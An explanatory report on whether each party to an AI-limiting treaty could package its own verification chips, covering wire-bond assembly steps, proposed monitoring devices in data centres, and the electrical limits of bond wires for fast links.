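# Can every party to an AI treaty package its own verification chips?

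## What is the claim about wire-bond packaging, and what do its terms mean?

A treaty limiting the development of artificial intelligence would need a way for each state to check what the others do with their computers. The largest AI systems run on accelerators, which are high-end processors such as data-centre GPUs. Satellite images can show roughly how big a data centre is, but not what the thousands of accelerators inside compute. Several research groups have therefore proposed verification chips. These small devices, installed in or near the computers, would measure, record or check how the accelerators run, so that a state could show it has kept to the rules.

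In arms control, the prover is the state whose activity is being checked, and the verifier is the state or body that examines the evidence. Under a mutual treaty, each state is both. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that rules on data-centre computing could become verifiable within a few years if governments put serious effort into it. One scheme it describes starts with building narrow-purpose verification hardware and installing it in data centres.

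Such hardware sits in the prover's building and produces evidence for the verifier, and either side could abuse it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that monitors the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The device must stop the prover from smuggling significant amounts of information past it, without letting the verifier use it to extract the prover's secrets. The verifier therefore receives only hashes, which are short fingerprints that identify a piece of data without revealing it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes that the prover and the verifier are each a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and that the verifier is trying to steal model weights, code and training data.

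Parties this suspicious will want to know who made the chip, and that involves more than one plant. A fabrication plant makes silicon discs called wafers, each carrying hundreds or thousands of copies of a circuit. A second plant, often in another country, cuts the wafer into bare pieces of silicon called dies and turns each die into a part that can be soldered to a circuit board. The industry calls this work packaging or assembly. Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* quotes an industry executive who wants a signed certificate at every hand-off, from wafer to die, from die to package and from package to circuit board.

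Whoever packages a chip handles the bare die, so a dishonest assembler could replace it with a different die, or mount a second one beside it, before sealing the package in black plastic. Cankaya and colleagues list "package-level die substitution" among the attacks that no software patch can fix once the hardware is in place. They take this point from *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey of chip-making security by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), which found no single countermeasure sufficient.

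### The argument and the main objection

One response is for every party to package its own verification chips. The case that this is feasible, and worth doing, has four premises:

1. Factories can make verification chips at mature nodes, meaning older processes of 28 nanometres or larger.
2. Such chips need only wire-bond packages, in which fine metal wires connect the die to the outside.
3. The United States, China and many other countries can do wire-bond packaging at home.
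4. A state that packages its own chips has one reason fewer to distrust them.

No published work appears to set out these premises together. They are reconstructed from proposals for monitoring devices, and the proposals support some much better than others.

The premise about mature nodes has the most support. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a secure processor that works alongside an AI chip and performs tasks such as saving snapshots of the chip's memory. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. MIRI's *Summary* of their report adds that such a monitor has a lighter workload and "could be easier to make than high-end AI chips". The *Summary* names no process node, so the figure of 28 nanometres is an inference. Old processes are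 attractive because many more companies run them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), TSMC of Taiwan dominated production below 7 nanometres as of 2023, and Samsung and Intel were the only other producers. It adds that Chinese investment may erode that concentration.

A simple circuit may still need to be fast. Cankaya and colleagues require their device to process millions of packets a second, the minimum for a single 100-gigabit link of the kind data centres commonly use at their edge.

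That requirement also affects the packaging premise, which the proposals do not directly support. The premise is based on ordinary industrial practice: small chips from old production lines, with a modest number of contacts, usually go into wire-bond packages because these are cheap. But a designer who needs many fast connections may choose a more expensive package even for a chip made on an old 28-nanometre line, so a verification chip could satisfy the first premise but not this one.

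How many countries need to package their own chips depends on the verification scheme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "mutually vetted devices" that intercept data travelling between AI chips. Both sides examine one device and come to accept it, and home packaging would mean that each state assembles dies of a shared design. Cankaya recommends that the field put little effort into processors that two rival states can both trust. In Cankaya's design, each side relies on its own chips and the two sides cross-check the outputs. Every member that wanted to verify for itself would then need its own supply, so it would matter much more how many countries can package chips.

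Cankaya also comes nearest to stating the premise about trust. The draft treats any information-processing chip "not domestically fabricated and assembled by the relying party" as permanently untrusted, even after inspection. Because this rule covers fabrication as well as assembly, a state that bought dies from a foreign factory and packaged them at home would not meet it. The historical precedent also concerns domestic chips. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post explaining Cankaya's proposal, says that decades of US–Russian arms-control talks never produced a chip design both sides could trust, although each side felt safe enough with its own domestic chips. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of hardware Trojans, malicious circuits hidden in a chip, mostly in the early stages of design and manufacturing, before an assembler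 touches the die. The premise should therefore remain the modest one stated above, that home packaging removes one opportunity for tampering and leaves others open.

The main objection is that a chip working beside an accelerator needs advanced packaging, a group of methods that join several dies inside one package with very dense connections. Far fewer companies can do this than can bond wires, so the dispute is largely about where the verification chip has to sit. Some proposals do put it that close. Cankaya and colleagues mention designs for chiplets (dies that work beside other dies in the same package) that monitor traffic between an accelerator and its memory. Baker and colleagues think network taps could be retrofitted to existing AI chips, which favours a separate and simpler part, but that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

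### How a wire-bond plant turns a wafer into parts

One example is the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip in most business laptops and many servers. It stores secret keys, computes hashes and signs them, which is much of what a simple verification chip would do. Infineon, a German chipmaker, sells one in a plastic package 5 millimetres square with 32 contacts, eight along each side. A thin sheet of etched or stamped copper, called a leadframe, holds the die and forms the package's outer contacts.

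**Thinning and dicing.** The wafer arrives about 0.75 millimetres thick. Tape protects the circuits on the front while a grinding wheel grinds the back down until the wafer is about 0.2 millimetres thick. The plant then sticks the wafer to a stretched film, and a diamond-edged saw cuts along the empty lanes between the circuits. The separated pieces, called dies, stay on the film in their original positions.

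The number of chips needed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Harack and colleagues estimate that the world's data centres hold millions to tens of millions of AI chips. A 200-millimetre wafer holds roughly 6,500 dies of 2 by 2 millimetres, or about 1,000 dies of 5 by 5 millimetres. At one monitor per accelerator, ten million of the larger dies would take about 10,000 wafers before losses, which many large mature-node factories can process in a month.

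In **die attach**, a machine pushes each die up from the film with needles, lifts it with a suction tip and sets it on the leadframe in a spot of silver-filled epoxy. An oven then hardens the epoxy. One leadframe sheet holds hundreds of chips, so the later steps handle them in bulk. Die attach is an obvious point for a substitution, because the dies are exposed and the machine picks up whichever ones are marked on an electronic map.

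In wire bonding, a machine feeds gold or copper wire, about 20 micrometres thick, through a ceramic tip. A spark melts the end of the wire into a ball. The tip presses the ball onto a metal pad near the edge of the die, and heat, force and ultrasonic vibration weld the two together. The tip then rises, draws the wire in a low loop to the matching contact on the leadframe, welds it there and breaks it off. The machine bonds one wire at a time and takes a few seconds for a part with 32 contacts and perhaps a few extra wires to ground.

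**Moulding.** A press forces epoxy mixed with silica powder over the whole sheet at around 175 degrees Celsius, and the epoxy sets over the dies and wires. Inspection is much harder after this step. X-rays will show the wires and the outline of the die, but to see the circuit itself an inspector has to remove the epoxy, usually with acid, and in practice the part can't be used afterwards.

**Plating and trimming.** The copper contacts on the underside are still bare, so a plating bath coats them with tin to make them take solder. Some assemblers skip the bath by buying leadframes that already have a suitable finish. A laser marks each part, and a saw cuts the sheet into separate chips. In older package styles, which have legs sticking out from the sides, a press trims and bends the legs instead.

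**Final test.** A handling machine places each chip in a socket, and a tester powers it up and compares its responses with the correct ones. Makers may also load a security chip's secret keys during testing, which gives whoever runs the tester a chance to copy them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), part of a programme of proposals for auditable chips that would monitor accelerators, calls for testing by a party other than the manufacturer, ideally an international body, several member states or both. Chips from each production line would go to test sites at random. Independent testers would catch a broken wire or a faulty circuit, but they would have more trouble detecting a substitute die built to give the correct responses.

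### The ladder of package types

The security chip's package is about the simplest in common use. More demanding chips need more contacts, shorter connections or several dies in one package, and each of these requires new tools and materials. The table lists package types from simplest to most complex.

| Package type | How the die connects | What the plant adds | Typical part |
|---|---|---|---|
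| Leadframe with wires | Wires to a patterned copper sheet | Grinder, saw, die-attach machine, wire bonder, moulding press; wire, glue, epoxy | Security chip |
| Substrate with wires | Wires to a small layered circuit board | Substrates from a specialist supplier; solder balls and an oven to melt them | Larger microcontroller |
| Flip chip on a substrate | Solder bumps or copper pillars under the die | A line that forms bumps on whole wafers; precise placement; finer substrates; resin to fill the gap | Server processor |
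| Interposer | Several dies side by side on a slab with very fine wiring | Chip-factory methods to make the slab; handling of very thin wafers; large substrates | AI accelerator with its memory |
| 3D stack | Dies on top of one another, with vertical connections | Metal-filled holes through the silicon; very exact alignment and bonding | High-bandwidth memory |

A leadframe has its contacts near the edges, which limits a package to tens of contacts, or a few hundred in the largest types. A substrate, the small circuit board inside the package, spreads the signals out to solder balls across the whole underside. The chip can then have several hundred connections while the plant keeps using the same wire bonders. A country with a wire-bond industry needs little new equipment to make this change, but it does need substrates.

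In flip-chip packaging, the assembler turns the die face down and joins it to the substrate through solder bumps or copper pillars instead of wires. The bumps can cover the entire face of the die, whereas bonding wires normally land in rows around its edge. A die 10 millimetres square has room for about 650 connections in a single row of pads spaced 60 micrometres apart, but more than 4,000 with bumps spaced 150 micrometres apart. Bumps are also much shorter than wires, which helps with fast signals and with power. Flip chip requires a bumping line, where machines deposit metal films, print patterns and plate the bumps onto the wafer before it is cut. That line looks more like a chip factory than a wire-bond shop does. Ordinary flip chip is nonetheless decades old and widespread, and this report does not count it as advanced packaging.

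Packaging counts as advanced once it uses an interposer, and it then requires more investment. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) cites a TSMC plan to spend $2.9 billion on one advanced-packaging plant in Taiwan.

A verification chip can have a different package type from the accelerator it monitors if the two are separate parts on one circuit board. Copper tracks on the board connect them, so the monitor can have a leadframe and bond wires even though the accelerator has an interposer and stacked memory. But a monitor inside the accelerator's package has to connect to the same interposer as the other chips there, so the company that assembles the accelerator also assembles the monitor.

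## Which verification chips have been proposed, and where would they sit?

Researchers have proposed putting verification chips at almost every level of a data centre, from a rack's power feed to the accelerator's silicon. Baker and colleagues divide the options into on-chip and off-chip. On-chip verification relies on security features inside the accelerator, such as secure boot, which allows a chip to start only with approved code. This gives the fullest view of a computation, but the chip's maker must build the features in, and the verifier may distrust that maker. Off-chip devices are separate parts, either network taps or analog sensors. They can only infer from outside what an accelerator is computing, but engineers can design them purely for security and attach them to accelerators already in use.

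Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the most detailed list of where verification chips could sit. In their design, called flexHEG, a guarantee processor monitors the accelerator, checks its use against agreed rules and signs a certificate of the result, so the underlying data can stay in the machine. A secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering. It could surround one chip, a server tray, a rack or, in the extreme case, the whole building. For verification alone, the enclosure only has to reveal a break-in, but if a treaty also requires that forbidden workloads cannot run, it has to disable the accelerator before the intruder can bypass the rules.

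Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, though they accept that less could be enough. Such a unit performs roughly 12 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips made with older manufacturing processes can reach that speed. Google's first TPU, a 28-nanometre AI chip from 2015, reached 92 trillion simpler 8-bit operations a second, but it drew about 40 watts, far more than a laptop's security chip. The packaging argument is therefore much stronger for a chip that only hashes and signs than for one that recomputes AI work.

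### Beside the data path: sensors and management modules

The simplest proposals use an **analog sensor**, which measures an accelerator's power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions without access to its data. A power sensor can be a small resistor in the supply line and a chip that measures the voltage across it. Operators could add such sensors to existing machines without interfering with the machines' work.

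Interpreting the readings is harder. If P(t) is an accelerator's power draw in watts and e(t) is the number of operations it completes per joule, the total over a period is:

operations = ∫ P(t) · e(t) dt

The sensor measures P, but e depends on the chip, its temperature and the workload. Baker and colleagues note that an AI chip may run at anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its peak speed. A further check would compare power draw over time with the pattern the declared workload should produce. Keeping errors small might require a sensor on every accelerator. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

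Sensors fit the packaging argument best of all the proposals. Suitable chips are cheap and common. For example, Texas Instruments sells the INA226 power monitor in a ten-contact leadframe package with bond wires.

Verification chips could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design, and that the prover scan the devices, take a random sample apart and oversee their manufacture and assembly. The verifier would want a supply chain it trusts and enclosures that show tampering. If each state assembled its own chips under these rules, it might have to let the other side watch the packaging line.

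A **security processor**, such as the Trusted Platform Module, observes even less. It sits on the server's main circuit board, usually on a slow serial connection, and stores hashes of the software the machine loads at start-up. Many servers already have one or a socket for one. Petrie and Aarne think existing security processors could meet at least a minimal version of their requirements. They also suggest OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, as a possible basis for a new guarantee processor. OpenTitan's main design has about 60 signal pins, few enough for a leadframe or a small substrate with wires. Dedicated security chips can still fail. Baker and colleagues cite a 2020 attack in which a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module despite its high security certification.

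The **server management module** has access to more information. Most servers contain a small extra computer that switches the machine on, monitors its fans and power supplies, and lets staff repair it remotely. The Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) is an industry standard that puts this computer on a removable board. NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators, takes a slightly smaller board with the same electrical connections. Petrie and Aarne consider the module one of the easier places for flexHEG logic because it already receives power readings and barely affects the accelerator's speed. It might also be able to read the accelerator's memory. But because it is off the main data path, an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

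Every chip on such a board could have a wire-bond package. ASPEED's management processors, which many servers use, come in thin packages with several hundred solder balls, a type that normally contains bond wires. The verification logic could run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Lattice sells a small security-oriented FPGA, the MachXO3D, in a 72-contact leadframe package and in larger ball-grid packages. AMD offers its 28-nanometre Artix-7 family in both wire-bond and flip-chip versions. Petrie and Aarne also see a security advantage in FPGAs because outsiders can audit the configuration and the chip's regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot.

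### On the cable: network taps

A network tap gives the verifier digital data instead of physical side effects. Baker and colleagues distinguish taps by how close they are to the accelerator. A chip-level tap would cover the accelerator's connections to memory or to neighbouring accelerators. Engineers would have to redesign the hardware to add one, because these connections carry terabytes a second, some are proprietary, and the memory shares a package with the accelerator. A server-level tap would cover the network cards, cables or switches between machines, where speeds are closer to 100 gigabytes a second and specifications are more open. It would miss data that stays inside the server. Cankaya and colleagues describe a device that would sit further out, on the link between the whole cluster and the outside world.

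Even at 100 gigabytes a second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it has to sample the traffic or process it immediately. If the traffic is encrypted, the verifier learns little from it unless the prover shares the keys with a device that both sides accept.

A retrofit on optical cables can start with a passive splitter, a glass part that diverts some of the light. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that suppliers already sell splitters in volume, and that automated stock-trading networks use FPGA taps that can handle 800 gigabits a second or more. It is still unclear whether splitters would work on the links that join accelerators into one computing system.

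A splitter contains no silicon, so the packaging problem lies in the electronics behind it, which must receive, hash and record the traffic. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, reports tests of this step. The firm aimed for a 400-gigabit link, which can carry up to 595 million packets a second if every packet is as short as the Ethernet standard allows. With the better hash algorithms, a server with a 32-core AMD processor kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but it fell behind on the shortest ones. The firm also tried NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. The card's cryptography hardware reached only 162 gigabits a second, because the data had to cross the card's memory twice.

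Putting a server on every link would take up a lot of space. Amodo plans to explore an FPGA version that could be much smaller, but it might not be simpler to package. FPGAs with links this fast use flip-chip packaging, and some use more advanced methods. AMD's largest Virtex UltraScale+ FPGAs join several dies on a silicon interposer. Altera's Agilex 7 puts its high-speed link circuits on separate chiplets and connects them through small silicon bridges. A 400-gigabit tap might therefore depend on advanced packaging even if it sits metres from the nearest accelerator.

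One way round this is to divide the work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* separates fast hardware, such as the computers that re-run workloads, from small devices that handle the security-critical steps. A state could then concentrate on making the small devices at home. But their jobs in the draft include hashing, and if they hash live traffic, they have to match the speed of the link.

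### On the data path: the interlock and the network card

A tap works on a copy of the traffic. Petrie and Aarne propose a stronger arrangement, in which the traffic has to pass through the verification component. They call this component an interlock. If everything that enters or leaves the accelerator goes through it, the verifier can treat the accelerator as a black box and need not trust its internal workings. They list four positions:

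- a block of circuits on the accelerator die;
- a chiplet beside that die;
- part of the high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory inside the accelerator's package;
- a separate component that acts as a network relay or switch.

Connections closer to the die carry much more data. By their figures, NVIDIA's H100 accelerator exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring accelerators and 128 gigabytes over the connection that leads to the wider network.

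Petrie and Aarne consider the **network interface card** the most promising component for outsiders to modify. The card connects a server to the rest of the cluster, so it handles the traffic of workloads spread over many machines. It can also read accelerator memory, and modern cards already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware. A company other than the accelerator's maker can supply the card, as Amazon is doing for NVL72 systems. Amazon's Nitro system also uses such cards to keep customers' virtual machines apart, which is a precedent for using one as a security boundary.

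Petrie and Aarne emphasise that the largest cloud companies already have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, which would be costly to replace. The network card also wouldn't cover traffic among the 72 accelerators in an NVL72, which runs over separate links. For the card to work as a true interlock, the secure enclosure would have to surround the whole rack, or other devices would have to cover the remaining connections.

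This preference complicates the packaging argument. The main hardware project that Petrie and Aarne recommend is an open-source circuit block, which they expect to take 10 to 40 person-years to design. A network-chip company could build the block into its own product. There would then be no separate guarantee processor to package, and whoever packaged the network chip would also package the verification logic. Network chips that run at data-centre speeds use flip-chip packaging. NVIDIA's ConnectX chips, which handle hundreds of gigabits per second, are flip chips on substrates, while Intel's I210, a 1-gigabit controller, fits in a 64-contact leadframe package.

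A less ambitious interlock might make wire bonding an option again. Petrie and Aarne say an interlock would be easier to build if it only read from a buffer on the data path and left encryption to other hardware. A network card could then carry two chips, a fast commercial one that handles the traffic and a slower guarantee processor that inspects samples of it. The verifier would have to trust the fast chip to supply accurate samples, which would make the interlock less secure.

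A **plug-in card** avoids changing the network. It would connect through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for adding devices to a computer, and read the accelerator's memory using direct memory access. An NVL72 tray has eight PCIe slots for storage drives, and some may be free. Slower PCIe devices generally work in faster slots, so a card that only sampled memory could use a modest wire-bond chip. Security is the weak point, because the data passes through several other components before reaching the card, and a sophisticated attacker might falsify it. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which protects data while the accelerator is using it, also blocks outside devices from reading memory this way.

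### Inside the accelerator

The remaining positions give the best access to data and the least independence from the accelerator's maker. A **guarantee chiplet** beside the accelerator die could monitor traffic to the memory or to other accelerators. Processors added to the memory stack itself could take snapshots and recheck a sample of computations. Memory makers are already working on stacks with built-in computing, though for efficiency rather than verification.

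**Logic on the accelerator die** would be printed together with the accelerator's own circuits, making it harder to divert accelerators before they received their verification hardware. An attacker would also find it very hard to alter signals that never leave the silicon. But auditors would have trouble examining logic spread through a proprietary chip, so Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping it in a dedicated block whose design the maker can publish. An essay from IFP, a Washington think tank, supports hardware-based verification inside AI chips and recommends a three-year programme of about $30 million to develop a guarantee processor, an interlock and a tamper-proof enclosure.

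Nobody can retrofit these versions to existing accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs, and that older accelerators would stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. On these estimates, the older accelerators would stop being useful for that work 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start changing the designs.

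Some versions need no new chip, so a party's ability to package its own chips is irrelevant to them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that changing a device's firmware, the low-level code stored in it, may sometimes be enough. NVIDIA's accelerators reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors for jobs such as security and chip management, and new firmware could give some of them verification duties. But a device with secure boot accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, so the verifier would need the manufacturer's cooperation and would have to rely on a chip it cannot easily audit.

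### What engineers are building in 2026

Two current projects use retrofits. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200 accelerators. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, which reruns a sample of an AI model's work and compares the results. The hardware in the firm's published hashing tests is very different from a home-packaged chip. The AMD server processor has several flip-chip dies on one substrate, and the BlueField-3 also uses flip chip. Amodo chose off-the-shelf equipment to test whether hashing at these speeds was possible, so a purpose-built device might not need the same packages.

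The other project comes from Lucid Computing, a start-up. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, with two servers of eight H100s each. The first configuration tests claims about where the computers are, how their operator uses them and which model they have loaded. It combines two of the retrofit options with an on-chip one:

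- An FPGA-based DC-SCM starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and signs the power readings.
- A programmable network card, the FlexNIC, limits and observes traffic. The system keeps summary measurements and not the contents.
- Security features built into the processors and accelerators vouch for the software and the model.

Another device, the assurance node, compares these signals with a signed description of the job and issues a receipt. The host institute will attack the system using a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance, and will publish the results even if they are bad. The attacks include faking power readings, swapping the memory chip that holds the firmware, and hiding messages in network traffic. One goal is to estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent on H100 benchmarks.

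Lucid says that this is not a treaty-grade system, and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand accelerators. Its plan does not name the FPGA or the network chip, so their packages are unknown. The management module could use an FPGA in a wire-bond package, but a FlexNIC for a modern AI cluster would almost certainly need a flip-chip package.

None of these proposals specifies a package for a finished verification device, so the last column of the table is an inference from comparable commercial parts.

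| Device | Position | Retrofit to existing machines? | Likely package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power or temperature sensor | Supply line, server or rack | Yes | Leadframe with wires |
| Security processor | Server's main circuit board | Often | Leadframe with wires, or small substrate with wires |
| Server management module | Removable board in the server | Yes, in compatible servers | Leadframe or substrate with wires for each chip |
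| Network tap | Cable between machines or at the cluster's edge | Yes, at server level or further out | Wires for slow links; flip chip for 100 gigabits and above, with interposers or silicon bridges in some large FPGAs |
| Replacement network card | Between the server and the cluster network | Yes, with the operator's cooperation | Flip chip for the network chip; wires possible for a separate guarantee processor |
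| Plug-in card | PCIe slot | Yes, if a slot is free | Wires if it only samples memory; flip chip at full speed |
| Guarantee chiplet | Inside the accelerator's package | No | Shares the accelerator's interposer |
| Logic in the memory stack | Inside the accelerator's package | No | Part of a 3D stack |
| Logic on the accelerator die | On the accelerator itself | Only as firmware on existing circuits | None of its own |

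## How much speed and heat can a wire-bond package handle?

Bond wires weaken fast signals, only a limited number fit around the edge of a die, and the epoxy that protects them traps heat. A chip that has to keep up with an accelerator's data can run into all three limits, while a power sensor stays far below them.

### Why a bond wire weakens fast signals

An electric current creates a magnetic field around its wire, and the field opposes any change in the current. This effect is inductance, which engineers measure in henries. For a straight wire of length l and radius r, *Superconducting Spiral Inductors for RF Reflectometry* (2026) uses a standard approximation:

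L ≈ (μ₀ · l / 2π) · [ln(2l / r) − 1]

Here μ₀ is the permeability of free space, a physical constant. For aluminium wire 50 micrometres thick, the paper gives an inductance of about 1 nanohenry per millimetre, plus or minus 20 percent. *Development of A 16:1 serializer for data transmission at 5 Gbps* (2024) gives the same figure for 25-micrometre wire, which is closer to what packaging plants use. Thickness makes little difference because it appears only inside the logarithm.

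The wire's impedance, its opposition to an alternating signal, is 2πfL ohms, where f is the signal's frequency and L is the wire's inductance. For a digital link, the relevant frequency is the Nyquist frequency, which is half the number of symbols sent per second. A 1-gigabit link with two voltage levels has a Nyquist frequency of 0.5 gigahertz, at which a 1-millimetre wire has an impedance of about 3 ohms. Faster data-centre links use four voltage levels, so each symbol carries two bits. One lane of such a link (one of several parallel channels) carries 106 gigabits a second as 53 billion symbols. Its Nyquist frequency is 26.6 gigahertz, at which the same wire has an impedance of about 167 ohms.

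Designers usually give circuit-board tracks an impedance of 50 ohms and match the chips to them, because part of a signal reflects back wherever the impedance changes. An extra 3 ohms hardly matters, but 167 ohms is more than three times the track's impedance. If a 50-ohm source feeds a 50-ohm receiver through the wire and nothing compensates for the inductance, the share of the power that arrives is 1 / [1 + (2πfL / 100)²], where f is the signal's frequency in hertz and L is the wire's inductance in henries.

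| Signal | Frequency | Impedance of a 1 mm wire | Power that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control bus of a power sensor | 3 MHz | 0.02 ohms | Practically all |
| 1 Gb/s, two levels | 0.5 GHz | 3 ohms | 99.9% |
| 6.6 Gb/s, two levels | 3.3 GHz | 21 ohms | 96% |
| 25.8 Gb/s, two levels | 12.9 GHz | 81 ohms | 60% |
| 106 Gb/s, four levels | 26.6 GHz | 167 ohms | 26% |

All About Circuits' *SPICE Simulation of Bond Pads and Package Pins* advises chip designers to account for bond wires and package pins at frequencies above about 50 megahertz. A power sensor's bus runs at a small fraction of that frequency.

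Real wires are often longer than a millimetre. *Millimeter-Wave Propagation within a Computer Chip Package* (2018) gives a range of 1 to 5 millimetres, compared with 0.1 millimetres or less for a flip-chip joint. In the simulations behind the 5-gigabit serializer, lengthening the wire from 1 to 5 millimetres cut the output circuit's bandwidth from 5.5 to 3.6 gigahertz. The tracks inside the package add inductance too.

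### How far engineers have pushed bond wires

Shortening a bond wire reduces its inductance. Using two wires in parallel for one signal can cut the inductance by up to half, if they are far enough apart that their magnetic fields don't reinforce each other. The design in *Microwave Package Design for Superconducting Quantum Processors* (2020) spreads the wires in a V shape for this reason. Fast links normally send each signal over a pair of conductors with opposite currents. If the two run close together, each cancels part of the other's field, which also lowers the inductance. A flat ribbon has less inductance than a round wire.

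Designers can also cancel some of the effect of the wire's inductance. LaMeres and Khatri add capacitance near the wire so that the two together behave more like a continuous transmission line. Matching a 1-nanohenry wire to a 50-ohm line takes about 0.4 picofarads. This works only up to a cutoff frequency, which is lower for longer wires.

*A Robust LC-π Matching Network for 112 Gb/s PAM4 Receiver* (2023) describes a 28-nanometre chip that uses the bond wire as one component of the receiver's input filter. In simulation, the filter met an industry standard for 112-gigabit lanes as long as the wire's inductance stayed between 0.15 and 0.25 nanohenries. The designers allowed for a range of inductance and made the filter adjustable because assembly machines cannot control a wire's shape and length exactly.

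That range corresponds to a single wire roughly 0.15 to 0.25 millimetres long. According to *Nanoscale broadband transmission lines for spin qubit control* (2012), wires shorter than 0.2 millimetres are difficult to make. The standard also covers only extra-short links, so a receiver that meets it might not be able to receive a signal from a cable or the far side of a server board.

Laboratories have also built fast wire-bonded hardware. Zwickel, Kemal and colleagues (2018), in *Electrically packaged silicon-organic hybrid (SOH) I/Q-modulator for 64 GBd operation*, drove an optical modulator, a chip that puts electrical signals onto light, at 64 billion symbols a second. Earlier published demonstrations with wire-bonded silicon modulators had reached at most 28 billion. The team made a ceramic circuit board whose contacts matched the chip's 0.1-millimetre spacing, and machined the mount so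 that the chip and board surfaces were at about the same height. They also used wedge bonding, which can form shorter wires than the ball bonding common in packaging plants.

The fastest published result appears to be in *Ultra-High-Speed 2:1 Digital Selector and Plasmonic Modulator IM/DD Transmitter*. Its transmitter, with ribbon bonds between two chips, reached 222 billion symbols a second, carrying more than 200 gigabits of useful data a second. The assembly measured less than 1.5 by 2.1 millimetres, and the driving chip was indium phosphide, not silicon. Neither experiment resembles a die on a leadframe, where the signal also has to travel through the package and its contacts.

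Commercial products are much slower. The *7 Series FPGAs Data Sheet* (2018) covers several 28-nanometre FPGA families from Xilinx, now part of AMD. The fastest lanes in the Artix-7 family, which comes in wire-bond and flip-chip versions, run at 6.6 gigabits a second. The flip-chip Kintex-7 reaches 12.5 gigabits a second, and the flip-chip Virtex-7 reaches 28.05.

The comparison isn't a clean test of packaging, because Xilinx also designed the Artix-7 circuits to save power. But the wires did cause trouble for Turker, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2013), who designed the 6.6-gigabit circuit to work in both kinds of package and had to deal with signal loss, an unsteady power supply and protection against static electricity. *Flip-chip Packages with Periphery Cu Pillar Bumps as Wire Bond Replacement* describes low-cost FPGAs moving from wires to copper pillars, mainly to fit in more connections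 and shrink the package, with better electrical performance as a further benefit. A patent application from March 2026, *BANDWIDTH FOR WIREBOND INTEGRATED CIRCUIT PACKAGE*, adds a metal structure to the substrate to offset the wires' inductance.

The package limits speed more than an older chip process does. *High-Linearity PAM-4 Silicon Micro-ring Transmitter Architecture with Electronic-Photonic Hybrid DAC* (2024) cites a 200-gigabit transmitter made at 28 nanometres and a 112-gigabit one made at 40. A state with a mature-node factory could therefore make circuits fast enough for a modern network lane but still lack a routine way to wire-bond them.

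### How many wires a fast link would take

A designer could try to make up for slow wires by using more of them. The largest wire-bond packages have plenty of outer contacts. ASE's *Wire Bond BGA* lists up to 1,520 solder balls, and Texas Instruments describes a similar type with up to 976. The space for bond pads along the edge of the die is a tighter constraint. Amkor's *MCM-PBGA* (2007), a data sheet from one of the largest contract assemblers, gives a minimum pad spacing of 2.4 thousandths of an inch, or about 60 micrometres, which limits a 10-millimetre die to about 650 pads in a single row around its edge. Extra rows add pads but require longer wires.

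The next table applies the Artix-7's 6.6 gigabits per second per lane to the data rates that Petrie and Aarne give for an accelerator's connections. Each lane needs two wires. An interlock needs twice as many wires as a chip that only receives data, because it also has to send the data on.

| Connection | Data rate | Lanes at 6.6 Gb/s | Signal wires to listen | Signal wires for an interlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
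| Network card | 100 GB/s | 122 | 244 | 488 |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 156 | 312 | 624 |
| NVLink, between accelerators | 900 GB/s | 1,091 | 2,182 | 4,364 |
| Accelerator memory | 3,000 GB/s | 3,637 | 7,274 | 14,548 |

These figures are minimums because they leave out the extra bits that links add to keep the two ends synchronised, and the network card's rate covers only one direction. An interlock for two-way network traffic would need 976 signal wires. No ordinary wire-bond package can reach the NVLink and memory figures.

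The chip also needs ground wires. When many outputs switch together, their combined return current flows through the ground connection, and the chip's internal ground voltage shifts by the connection's inductance multiplied by the current's rate of change. NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command for ships and their systems, identifies this connection as the most critical one for switching noise. If 100 outputs each switch 10 milliamps in a tenth of a nanosecond, and ten 1-nanohenry wires share the return current, the ground shifts by 1 volt, more than the roughly 0.9 volts that power a typical 28-nanometre circuit. Paired signals largely avoid this because one current rises as the other falls, but they use twice as many wires.

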